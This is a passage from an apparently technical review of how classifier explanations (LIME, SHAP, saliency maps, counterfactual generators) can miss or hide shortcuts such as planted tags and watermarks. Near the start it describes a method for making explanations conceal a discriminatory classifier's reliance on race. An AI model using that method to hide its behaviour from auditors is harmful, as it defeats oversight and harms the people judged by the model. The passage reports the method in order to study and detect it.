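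The team tested the attack on LIME and SHAP, a widely used software package that estimates Shapley values, using tables of personal data rather than photographs. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME ranked the harmless feature above race in every held-out case. The attack worked less often on SHAP, moving race out of first place in 84% of cases with one harmless feature and in 67% with two. The version aimed at SHAP also reproduced the discriminatory classifier's decisions for only 91% of defendants, so concealing the bias meant changing some decisions.

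Realistic fills offer some protection because the attack fails if the detector cannot recognise altered inputs, but how much depends on the generator. The attack on SHAP began to work when the detector's F1 score, which combines its misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was only about 0.45. An attacker who knew which inpainter an auditor used could train a detector on its output, and small artefacts might be enough for the detector to recognise the fills.

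Saliency maps that use gradients are open to a related trick. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that any classifier can be replaced by one that gives the same outputs on all the data but has a gradient map close to whatever map its designer wants. The proof assumes that real data vary in only a few of the directions in which an input could vary, so training determines what a classifier does only along those directions. If the data vary in $d$ directions out of $D$, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the wanted one, suitably scaled, is at most $d/D$. A 224 × 224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers, so if photographs varied in only 1,000 directions, the error would be less than 0.01.

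Their simplest example is a bank whose classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a column for tax, which is always 40% of income. It can then add the term

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$$

without changing any decision, because the term is always zero. The weights become 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the 0.9 for gender looks negligible beside them. Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data, and report that this makes the maps much harder to manipulate.

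Frye and colleagues describe a less deliberate form of concealment. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The revised network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks.

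They see the zero as missing a bias that is still there. The zero could also be accurate, because the revised network may no longer use the sex column and may rely instead on other columns correlated with it. Checking whether the decisions still track sex requires the conditional values, but the marginal values are better for finding out which columns the network uses.

### The case for breaking the correlation

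Frye and colleagues present the stability of their explanations as a general advantage. Two classifiers that agree on all realistic inputs always get the same conditional explanation, because the method uses only realistic inputs. This defeats the bank's trick, but it also makes a perfect shortcut impossible to detect. If every horse photograph had a tag and no other photograph did, a classifier that relied on the tag would get the same explanation as one that relied on the horse.

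Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, examine an abstract version of this limiting case. Two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the function returns the first feature. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25, although the function never uses the second. Marginal fills give the unused feature 0, which Janzing and colleagues regard as a minimum requirement for an explanation.

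Their argument rests on cause and effect. Horses and tags go together in the world because of how people took and published the photographs. Inside the computer, however, the two are separate inputs, and a program can change one without the other. To find out what an input does to the output, the program should set that input and leave the others to vary as they normally would, instead of letting them adjust to match. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for such interventions,

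$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_H)],$$

where $Y$ is the classifier's output. The right-hand side is the marginal fill. Nobody has to know why horses and tags occur together to calculate it.

The designers of SHAP defined its values with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the definition should have used marginal averages. They wrote partly to discourage "improvements" such as the method in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), which estimates the conditional averages. That paper warns that ignoring dependence between features can make explanations very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

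Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, and found the marginal values more accurate. They defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. In a linear model, this equals the feature's marginal Shapley value, so the tests measure how far conditional values differ from marginal ones but can't determine which are right. The main weakness of marginal fills also doesn't appear in tests on linear models, because these models apply the same rule to strange combinations of inputs as to common ones, whereas an image classifier may not.

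Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between marginal and conditional fills a "catch-22". Their example against marginal fills is a table in which one column is the product of two others, so replacing that column alone produces a row that could never occur. They also show that, under conditional fills, adding a redundant feature changes how credit is divided among the features even when the classifier behaves as before.

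Their point about redundancy matters for saliency maps, which divide an object into many regions. Say a program splits the horse into head and body, and each shows the animal well enough to predict the tag. The tag now comes first in only a third of the orders, so the conditional values become

$$\text{tag: } \tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.05) = 0.20, \qquad \text{head and body: } \tfrac{1}{3}(0.45) = 0.15 \text{ each.}$$

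The horse's total rises from 0.225 to 0.30 and overtakes the tag's. If the program split the horse into 15 such patches, the tag would get about 0.08 and the horse would get 84% of the credit. The tag would still be the brightest single patch, because each part of the horse would get only about 0.03, but a viewer could easily mistake the result for a map of a horse. With marginal fills, the tag gets 0.5 no matter how many patches the program splits the horse into.

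### What the user wants to know

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither fill is right in general. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model uses. The team trained a linear model on records from LendingClub, a lending website, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with each fill. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the marginal fill. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, but it fits the applicant's needs, because changing a feature that the model ignores won't help them get a loan.

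A biologist looking for genes that affect drug response, by contrast, has no interest in the particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes left out of the model, which helps the biologist.

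Even in the example that favours conditional fills, marginal values gave a similar benefit when the model was fitted to spread its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the conditional quantities.

Frye and colleagues also found that conditional values describe the data. Using a survey of drug use, they trained one classifier to predict LSD use from ten other drugs, then trained 1,024 separate classifiers, one for every subset of the ten. Each drug's conditional value for the single classifier agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding that drug to the separate classifiers. Frye and colleagues explain this by showing that the conditional values of a perfect predictor depend only on how well each feature predicts the label.

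But being true to the data does not guarantee a sensible account of causes. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Apart from random noise, the reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams and $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 129 is typical of a healthy person who ate 110 grams and of a diabetic who ate 10. Among people with the same reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and conditional Shapley values link carbohydrates with a lower chance of the disease. A hurried reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against it. Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other features as interventions, which requires a diagram of what causes what. Their method explains the disease and not a given classifier,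 so it does not tell an auditor which fill to use.

Chen and colleagues think that most explanations should be true to the model, and this seems clearly right when the user is looking for a shortcut. A user who worries about the tag fears that the classifier will be used on photographs of horses without one. A conditional fill instead estimates what the classifier would typically return for photographs like those in the collection. If only the horse is visible, that estimate is 0.95 for the tag-only classifier, which is correct and misleads only someone who takes it as a forecast for horses without tags.

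Conditional values can still give useful grounds for suspicion. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The conditional values gave the index some importance anyway, because it correlates with columns the model did use, such as waist circumference. The researchers suggest using this effect to detect models that infer a sensitive attribute from other information. For the horse classifier, such a result would show that the score correlates with both the horse and the tag, but not which one the classifier uses.

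The two sides also mean different things by "realistic". A picture can be realistic because it looks like a photograph or because its combination of contents is common in the data. A horse with no tag in the corner looks like an ordinary photograph, even though only 5% of the horse pictures in the example have an empty corner. An explanation could therefore break the correlation and still give the classifier a natural-looking picture. This is easy with the tag, because a picture of a horse looks natural with or without it. It is harder with a ship, which rarely looks natural on a background from a random photograph.

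### Compromises

ManifoldShap, a method from 2023, tries to combine the two approaches. As *GRAIL* describes it, the method uses marginal fills but restricts them to a region of realistic inputs. Two of its three authors, Blöbaum and Minorics, had earlier joined Janzing in arguing for marginal fills. In the horse example, the outcome would depend on whether that region includes rare photographs such as those of untagged horses. If it does, the tag can keep all the credit. If it doesn't, every horse given to the classifier has a tag, and the horse regains some credit.

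*GRAIL* describes each stretch of a signal, such as one wave of a heartbeat, by a few named features like its height and width. By default, it draws the value of a missing feature independently of the others, then uses a generator to produce a plausible stretch of signal with those values. This breaks the links between features but leaves no obvious seams in the signal. A version for photographs would need a generator with separate settings for the horse and the tag, so someone would already have to know about the tag.

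The paper's results also show how much an explanation's score depends on the inputs used to test it. On artificial signals, *GRAIL* had a faithfulness score of 0.872 when the test replaced parts of the signal with generated ones, but −0.184 when it used cruder replacements. On heartbeats, the scores were 0.828 and 0.374. A ranking of explanation methods can therefore depend on whether the test's designers think inputs should be realistic.

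Chen and colleagues hoped for a more complete solution, in which a model's inputs would be independent factors. Conditional and marginal fills would then be the same, and changing one factor would not produce an impossible input. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) tries something similar for radar images. It trains a GAN on the images and a second network to convert each image into the GAN's code, and it uses the code to handle the dependence between pixels.

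This settles the dispute only if the numbers in the code vary independently and each controls one thing. A GAN trained on the biased horse photographs might store the horse and the tag in the same number, as the autoencoder in the earlier X-ray example did with the collapsed lung and the chest tube. Changing that number would always produce a realistic picture without separating the horse from the tag.

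## What have tests with known shortcuts found?

The disagreement over realistic fills is hard to settle with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows for certain what a classifier uses in them. Researchers can get around this with a *planted-shortcut test*, in which they add a cue to the training pictures so that it goes with one class, and train a classifier on the result. They then confirm that the classifier relies on the cue, usually by adding it to test pictures or removing it and recording how the score changes. Finally, they check whether an explanation method reveals the cue.

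A good test confirms that the classifier relies on the cue, because the classifier may have learned the object instead, and a map that marks the object would then be right. It also includes a control classifier trained on pictures in which the cue is unrelated to the class. If the explanation marks the cue equally for both classifiers, it reflects the picture rather than what the classifier learned.

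When the explanation uses a generator, the result also depends on the generator's training images. Researchers may train it on the same altered images as the classifier, on the unaltered originals, or on another collection. Only the first choice exposes both models to the planted bias.

### Planted marks on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted three cues in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The cues were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a pattern of bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the machine can cause, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the picture. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, adding a cue to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays that showed the condition and to none of the others.

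Each cue appeared as often in the test X-rays as in the training X-rays. The AUC rose with the share of X-rays that had the cue and was almost perfect at 100%, so the classifiers with the strongest shortcuts would have scored best in an ordinary evaluation.

The team compared six explanation methods. Five explained a standard neural network: LIME, SHAP, two gradient methods called Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and Latent Shift, the autoencoder method for X-rays. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier with a built-in explanation. Its GAN-based generator maps how the X-ray differs from one without the disease, and a simple logistic regression makes the diagnosis from that map.

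The main score was the share of the cue's pixels that ranked in the top 10% of the map. Sun and colleagues calculated it only on images where adding or removing the cue flipped the prediction, up to 100 per test, so they knew the cue mattered in each one. They also compared the maps of the same X-ray with and without the cue, which should differ if the predictions do.

Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the vertical lines. The team explains this by noting that SHAP works with patches, and one patch can completely cover a small tag. In their example with the lines, only Attri-Net marked the cue clearly enough for a person to see. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier had learned the shortcut.

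Attri-Net's generator is part of the classifier, so it learned from the marked X-rays, but it still exposed the mark as a cue. This is probably because healthy X-rays never carried the mark. A generator that has learned to make an X-ray look healthy should therefore remove the mark as well as shrink the heart, and both changes appear on the map. Sun and colleagues found that Attri-Net also highlighted features of the heart, whereas SHAP tended to highlight only the mark. Their score doesn't penalise highlighting other features. The extra highlighting is harmless in Attri-Net because the diagnosis is based on the map. If a separate classifier were under study, the same map wouldn't show which of the two changes that classifier had responded to.

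Latent Shift performed worse than the two leading methods. Sun and colleagues used the default settings for every method and do not describe the training data for Latent Shift's autoencoder. If they used the published autoencoder, it was trained on four other X-ray collections that lacked the planted marks, so it may have been unable to reproduce them.

Earlier results for methods without a generator were mixed. Sun and colleagues describe two studies by Adebayo and co-workers. In the first, from 2020, many methods revealed that a classifier was telling birds from dogs by the background. The second, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), tested four gradient methods on X-rays of hands and knees and judged them ineffective. Most planted-shortcut tests are weak on unknown shortcuts, because measuring the heat over a tag requires knowing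 to look at the tag. A doctor who doesn't know about the tag may see a warm corner on one map among hundreds and think nothing of it.

### A watermark that stands out regardless

Guided Backpropagation's result suggests that some maps mark a cue because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this on three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 classifiers on each version, one for each combination of five ways of splitting the photographs and five random starting points.

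The classifiers trained on the confounded version clearly used the shortcut. Their average AUC was 92.3% on test photographs with the same bias and 79.0% on balanced ones. The classifiers trained on balanced photographs scored between 88.6% and 89.2% on all three kinds of test set.

The team then made maps with five methods, including two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs. They measured the average heat inside the watermarked area relative to the average over the whole picture. All five methods highlighted the watermark regardless of the classifier's training data. Whether the test picture contained a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in relative heat, while whether the watermark had been correlated with a class in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps resembled the output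 of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the classifier at all.

Clark and colleagues conclude that such maps mostly reflect conspicuous structures in the picture. They expect an important feature to carry information about the class, but faithfulness does not require this, because a classifier can respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class. Classifiers trained without watermarks had an AUC of 89.8% on clean photographs, 87.1% when half the photographs had a watermark, and 84.7% on the confounded test set. The unfamiliar watermark therefore affected their scores, so a map that highlighted it was not entirely wrong. The more serious problem is that the maps hardly distinguished these classifiers from the ones that depended on the watermark.

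The finding weakens the heatmap evidence in the horse case, because a tag is the kind of sharp-edged mark these methods highlight. It doesn't weaken the evidence from the cut-and-paste experiments, since those measured the classifier's output directly.

Clark and colleagues used no generator. Methods that replace a region of an image and record the classifier's score have some protection against highlighting a watermark merely because its edges are sharp. If the classifier ignores the watermark, replacing it doesn't change the score. These methods' errors depend on what fills the replaced region.

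### Adding and removing a suspected cue

Counterfactual methods usually edit an image to flip the classifier's answer, then leave a person to look for the cue among the changes. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, instead start with one suspected cue, such as a pacemaker. The generator adds or removes it, and the classifier scores the original and edited images. Weng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of COVID-19 classifiers by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee as an example of work that uses explanations of individual X-rays to highlight possible shortcuts. They object that someone has to inspect such explanations one at a time, and that this approach does not easily measure how much a classifier relies on the cue.

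Their method, FastDiME, works in four steps:

1. The team trains a network to recognise the cue. This network is separate from the classifier under suspicion.
2. A diffusion model redraws the photograph from a partly noised copy, while the cue network steers it towards a picture with or without the cue.
3. From halfway through, the program compares the emerging picture with the original and restores the original wherever the two differ only slightly. This limits the edit to a small area.
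4. The suspected classifier scores both pictures, and the average difference over many pictures measures its reliance on the cue.

To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers with a shortcut cue in 100%, 75% or 50% of the training pictures of the class. At 50%, the cue carried no information. Each cell below gives the results in that order. The second column shows the AUC on test pictures with the same bias as the training set, and the third shows the AUC on balanced test pictures.

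| Cue and class | AUC, same bias | AUC, balanced | Fall in score when cue removed | Rise in score when cue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.98 / 0.80 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.40 / 0.14 / −0.01 | 0.26 / 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.98 / 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.01 / −0.01 | 0.22 / 0.10 / 0.02 |
| Ruler, malignant skin lesion | 0.98 / 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.01 / −0.04 | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.03 |
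| Smile, age | 0.98 / 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.27 / 0.04 / −0.04 |

The edits moved the scores most for the classifiers with the strongest shortcuts, so the method can expose a bias and roughly rank its strength. But the results depended on whether the edit added or removed the cue. The classifier that had always seen pneumothorax with a chest drain did far worse on balanced X-rays, so it almost certainly relied on the drain. Removing the drain lowered its score by only 0.04, while adding one raised it by 0.22. The edits may have left traces of the drain behind, or the classifier may have been so confident that losing one piece of evidence made little difference. An auditor who only removed cues would have missed most of this shortcut and seen a change of only 0.01 for the 75% ruler shortcut.

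Weng and colleagues also report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. For pacemakers it was 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12. The 0.12 is for the classifier with no reason to use pacemakers, so editing a picture changes the score somewhat even without a shortcut, and 0.15 is barely larger. The signed changes in the table separate these two classifiers better (0.14 against −0.01 for removal) because random changes largely cancel out.

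The team trained diffusion models for the medical collections and reused an existing one for faces. The three classifiers in each row differed in bias but scored the same edited pictures, so the generator alone cannot explain the differences in their results.

Weng and colleagues say an important limitation is that their method depends on unbiased image generation, since the generator might change the disease along with the cue. They tried to prevent this by training the medical cue networks only on patients with the disease, so that a network could not confuse a pacemaker with an enlarged heart. This keeps that confusion from affecting how the networks steer the diffusion model, but the diffusion model itself may still have learned to associate the cue with the disease.

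The balanced X-ray classifier provides some evidence that removing a pacemaker didn't also shrink the heart. If it had, a classifier that judged the heart would have lowered its score, and this one didn't. This check depends on how well the classifier performs, and its AUC on balanced X-rays was 0.73. For faces, removing a smile and adding one both lowered the balanced classifier's score, which looks more like a side effect of editing than a learned link between smiling and age.

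### Leaving the search to find the cue

FastDiME's audit works only if someone already suspects the cue. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested methods that have to find the cue themselves. They added a copyright tag to the corner of CelebA faces so that it correlated with smiling. In Square, an artificial dataset, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background is correlated with it. From Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue, they chose images so that every tumour came from one hospital and every healthy sample from another.

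The comparison included DiME, ACE, FastDiME (used here, as usual, to flip the classifier's answer) and the team's own method, SCE. SCE also edits pictures through a diffusion model, but it follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, whose answer is harder to change with meaningless patterns. When SCE makes a second counterfactual image, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

The most informative score is called gain, and it comes from using the explanations to repair the classifier. The program makes counterfactual images that flip the classifier's answer. An "oracle", a second classifier trained without the planted bias, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the picture joins the training data under its original label. After retraining, the researchers measure how much of the error on unbiased test pictures has gone:

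$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

Gain is sensitive to the kind of failure that shared bias would cause. If the generator removes only the tag, the classifier that recognises horses by the tag changes its label to "not a horse" but the oracle still labels the picture a horse, so the picture becomes a useful training example. If the generator removes the horse as well, the classifier and oracle agree, and the program discards the picture. A generator that always changed cue and object together would therefore produce no gain. Low gain can also have other causes, because a method can score badly by failing to change the classifier's label or by changing it with invisible patterns.

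Two follow-up papers from overlapping teams repeated the comparison. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) focuses on repairing classifiers, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) reports a larger benchmark. The table gives the gains from all three papers, with the repair paper's accuracies converted to gains.

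| Method | Tag, first comparison | Tag, repair study | Square, first comparison | Square, repair study | Square, 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.8 |
| DiME | 3.0 | 22.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 69.1 |
| FastDiME | 8.25 | 18.9 | −3.3 | 75.7 | 66.3 |
| SCE | 69.6 | 58.0 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 90.6 |

SCE led every time, though only barely in the repair study's test with the tag. The teams behind all three tests also developed SCE. The other methods' results on Square are unstable. FastDiME made the classifier slightly worse in one study and removed three quarters of its errors in another. The strength of the bias differed (96% in the repair study and 98% in the benchmark), and other details probably did too. A single planted-shortcut test is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on the next one.

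Most of DiME's edits to the tagged faces apparently exploited quirks of one network, which explains some of the poor results in the first comparison. DiME flipped the classifier's answer on 88.5% of these faces, but only 12.4% of those flips also worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier. On Square, where the classifier relied on the background, DiME scored 0 on a measure of how often the counterfactual changes the dominant feature.

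Bender and colleagues also tested SCE with parts removed. Without the diffusion model, its gain on Square dropped from 93.4 to 32.8, and the share of flips that carried over to the copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. This is the most direct evidence in the three papers that a generator can help expose a bias. But the generator wasn't sufficient, since SCE flipped only 2% of the pictures without the smoothed copy of the classifier. Bender and colleagues name the diffusion model's design but not the pictures it was trained on, so the paper doesn't show whether a generator with the planted bias would have done as well.

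### Before and after a repair

Bender and colleagues used SCE to make counterfactuals of the same images before and after they retrained the classifier to repair it. SCE first changed the copyright tag, and after the repair it changed the facial expression. On Square, it changed the background before the repair and the square afterwards. For blond hair, it first added or removed makeup and later altered the hair.

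If the generator alone had determined what changed, retraining the classifier should have made no difference. The published pictures are a small selection, but the accuracy results support them. On the tagged faces, average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and tag rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. On Square, the team also tried an adviser that accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random. The classifier's accuracy fell back to chance, so the extra pictures alone did not explain the improvement.

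One of their shortcuts occurred naturally in the data. A set of 1,507 microscope pictures of rat ovaries shows follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, at an early or a growing stage. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based on size alone would be right for 82% of the pictures. The team had already identified size as a problem in preliminary analyses. The first counterfactual images changed the size of the follicle, and those made after the repair changed the inner cells. Average accuracy over the four combinations of stage and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

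### When shared training data helps

These results are compatible with the shared-bias argument, but they also show why many researchers train the generator on the classifier's own data. Other training images may not include a particular hospital's tag or staining, and if the generator cannot draw such a cue, its images will not reveal that the classifier relies on it. According to Bender and colleagues, every explainer in the 2026 benchmark needs a generative model trained on the dataset in question.

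In one of the benchmark's examples, an image generator trained on the same data as the classifier exposed a shortcut. The team trained a classifier to tell freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet, using features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. Their own method, DiDAE, edits a picture's description in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, then turns the new description into a picture with a diffusion decoder that was also trained on ImageNet. The team searched a public list of 6,144 directions in CLIP's descriptions, each supposed to correspond to one visual feature. They counted a direction only when the edited picture changed the real classifier's prediction and a check of that picture with CLIP confirmed that the intended feature had changed.

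Rail tracks came second on the resulting list, with 40 confirmed flips, and graffiti came third. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. Retraining the classifier not to rely on tracks raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The gain is small and rests on few pictures, since only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars in the test had tracks. Many of the edits also rebuilt the whole scene, and some left an empty track that the classifier called a freight car. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier had only two possible answers.

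In another example, the team planted a shortcut by filtering the training pictures so that jets of water appeared with fireboats. DiDAE ranked the jet first. A simplified model of the classifier predicted 444 flips, of which 109 occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed the second check. For a direction labelled "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 predicted flips survived the checks, so without them a meaningless direction would have ranked second. However, the test was easier than an ordinary search because the team had used the same direction to plant the cue. The generator also had not learned the strengthened link, because the team filtered the classifier's pictures and reused their ImageNet decoder.

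The generator must be able to draw the cue and to change it without also changing the object. The benchmark compared DiDAE with an older diffusion autoencoder, DAE, which makes one overall change for each classifier. The task was to recognise blond hair after training on pictures in which hair colour predicted sex 98% of the time. A single DAE edit changed hair, makeup and apparent sex together, and its gain was 5.0, with a standard deviation of 13.8 over four runs. DiDAE changed the attributes one at a time, and its gain was 35.5, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The two methods also differ in their encoders and in how far they move, so changing attributes separately may not explain the whole difference.

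DiDAE's ability to separate the attributes of faces came partly from CelebA's labels, which record hair colour and sex. The team aligned DiDAE's directions with those labels. They used no such labels on the tissue pictures, where DiDAE's gain was again higher, at 35.0 against 12.5. That comparison is less secure because the results varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 10.0 and 22.2).

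How well a generator can separate two features should also depend on how many exceptions its training data contains. If 95% of 10,000 horse photographs have a tag, the other 500 are probably enough for it to learn what an untagged horse looks like. An unguided inpainter will still paint the tag 95% of the time, but a search guided by the classifier can push the generator towards the exceptions. Shared training data is therefore less of a problem for guided counterfactuals than for fills drawn at random. If the two features always occur together, the generator has to produce one without the other with no examples to learn from.

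The repair study's method improved classifiers even when every training picture followed the planted link between tag and smile. If the diffusion model was trained on the same pictures, it must have separated the two without a single example of them apart. If it was trained on the original faces, it had plenty of smiles without tags to learn from. The improvement in accuracy fits both readings, though they have opposite implications for shared bias. In the benchmark, each generator is similarly described as learning from "the dataset", which could mean all of it or only the deliberately skewed part used to train the classifiers.

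### The comparison that would test the argument

A direct test of the shared-bias argument would keep one classifier fixed and train the same generator twice, once on the biased pictures and once on pictures in which the cue and the class are independent, so that any difference between the two explanations would come from the generator's data. None of the planted-shortcut tests described here does this. Weng and colleagues kept the generator fixed and varied the classifier, and the three comparisons of counterfactual methods changed the search procedure along with everything else.

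Li and Xu's experiment with photographs of toys comes closest to this test. They compared generators trained on skewed and balanced data but produced no saliency maps. Testing an inpainter would require little more than the horse photographs, a program to paste in the tag, and two training runs. The earlier calculation predicts a tenfold difference in the tag's importance, but the difference between two real inpainters might be much smaller, for instance if the biased one often failed to paint a legible tag.

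## How can the generator be checked?

The horse calculations assumed an inpainter that puts the tag back in 95% of its fills. With a real inpainter, an auditor can measure that rate. The auditor can also swap the generator, score its reconstructions or test its predictions. Some of these checks have published results behind them, while others are proposals that follow from the argument about shared bias and still need testing.

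### Counting how often the cue comes back

In the proposed cue-redrawing check, the auditor takes photographs that contain the suspected cue, cuts the cue out with enough margin to leave no trace, has the generator fill each hole many times, and counts how often the cue returns. Agarwal and Nguyen ran a similar test with cut-out birds but did not count the fills that contained a bird, which would have distinguished redrawn birds from telltale habitats.

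The count means little without a comparison. If the generator adds a tag to 95% of horse images, the auditor can remove the same corner from photographs of cars and boats and have the generator fill it in. Tags in only 5% of those would show that the generator has linked tags with horses, while a rate near 95% would show only that it tends to put tags in corners. The most important comparison is with horse photographs from another source, ideally the place where people will use the classifier. If 2% of those have a tag, the generator's rate of 95% is a strong warning.

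Generators can also exaggerate patterns in their training data. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls this "amplification bias". If 80% of the training horses carried a tag and the inpainter painted one on 99%, the tag's importance for a classifier that uses only the tag would be 0.01 instead of 0.20.

The same fills could correct the map. The auditor sorts them by whether they contain the cue, averages the classifier's score in each group, and recombines the averages at the rate $r$ found elsewhere:

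$$F_r = r\,\bar{f}_{\text{with cue}} + (1-r)\,\bar{f}_{\text{without cue}}.$$

In the horse example, the two averages are 1 and 0. With $r = 0.02$, the score without the original tag becomes 0.02 and the tag's importance rises from 0.05 to 0.98. This method is also untested, and with 100 fills the second average would come from only about five pictures.

Small samples can make a generator look less varied than it is. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five text-to-image models for pictures of everyday objects, sometimes mentioning a group of people. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 pictures shared some attribute, such as a rose gold colour for women's laptops. But a model that used another colour 14% of the time would still produce 20 pictures in the same colour about 5% of the time.

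A high count doesn't show that the classifier uses the cue, and people can only count cues they have thought of. The hole must also cover the whole cue, because an inpainter can extend a visible patch of sea even if it hasn't learned that ships tend to appear with water.

### Looking at single fills

To look for an unsuspected cue, the auditor can save every fill and sort them by the classifier's score. In the horse example, the 5 or so fills in 100 that lack the tag would come last, with a score of 0. An auditor who compared them with five high-scoring fills could notice the difference without having suspected the tag.

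A real classifier's scores would also vary for other reasons, such as a blurred patch or a stray object, so one odd fill is weak evidence. A group of low-scoring fills deserves a closer look if they all lack a feature that the high-scoring fills contain. This check is also a proposal, and it fails when the fills don't vary.

### Changing the generator

The auditor can also repeat the explanation with a generator trained on other data, keeping the classifier, the photographs, the regions and the search the same. In the earlier calculation, the tag's importance rose from 0.05 to 0.50 when the generator was trained on photographs in which tags and horses were unrelated. A rise like that would be good reason to suspect that the classifier and the original generator share a bias.

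Two generators can also disagree because of their design. *GRAIL*, the method for time series, tested three kinds of generator on the same artificial signals. Its faithfulness score, measured with generated replacements, was 0.662 with a Gaussian process (a statistical model of smooth curves), 0.610 with a variational autoencoder and 0.430 with a diffusion model. The diffusion model's score was averaged over an eighth as many random orderings, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two. An auditor should keep the design fixed where possible, retrain the original generator from a new random start, and give weight only to differences larger than those the retraining produces.

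Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, show that a classifier can be explained using a generator that wasn't trained on the classifier's data. Their classifier, trained on CelebA, labeled faces as attractive or not, and they explained it with StyleGAN2, a ready-made GAN. They trained a small network to shift the GAN's input so that a face gained or lost one of six attributes, including heavy makeup, baldness and youth. They then measured how often each shift reversed the classifier's label on 200 generated faces.

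This separates the two models less than it seems to, because the small network learned its attributes from a second classifier that was also trained on CelebA. If makeup is correlated with youth in CelebA, that classifier can pass the correlation on to the shifts even if the GAN was never trained on CelebA. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not effectively separate the effects of different attributes. An auditor who changes the generator should therefore also check the training data of any model that steers it.

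Another approach is to train the generator on balanced data. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN on 2,500 pictures of men and 2,500 of women from each of four groups: Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White. The pictures came from a celebrity dataset that was more than 75% male. Before using the GAN to test commercial face software, the team had five people judge 400 of its images. In seven images (1.75%), most of the judges saw a different gender from the one the team had requested. The average quality rating was 3.39 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between groups.

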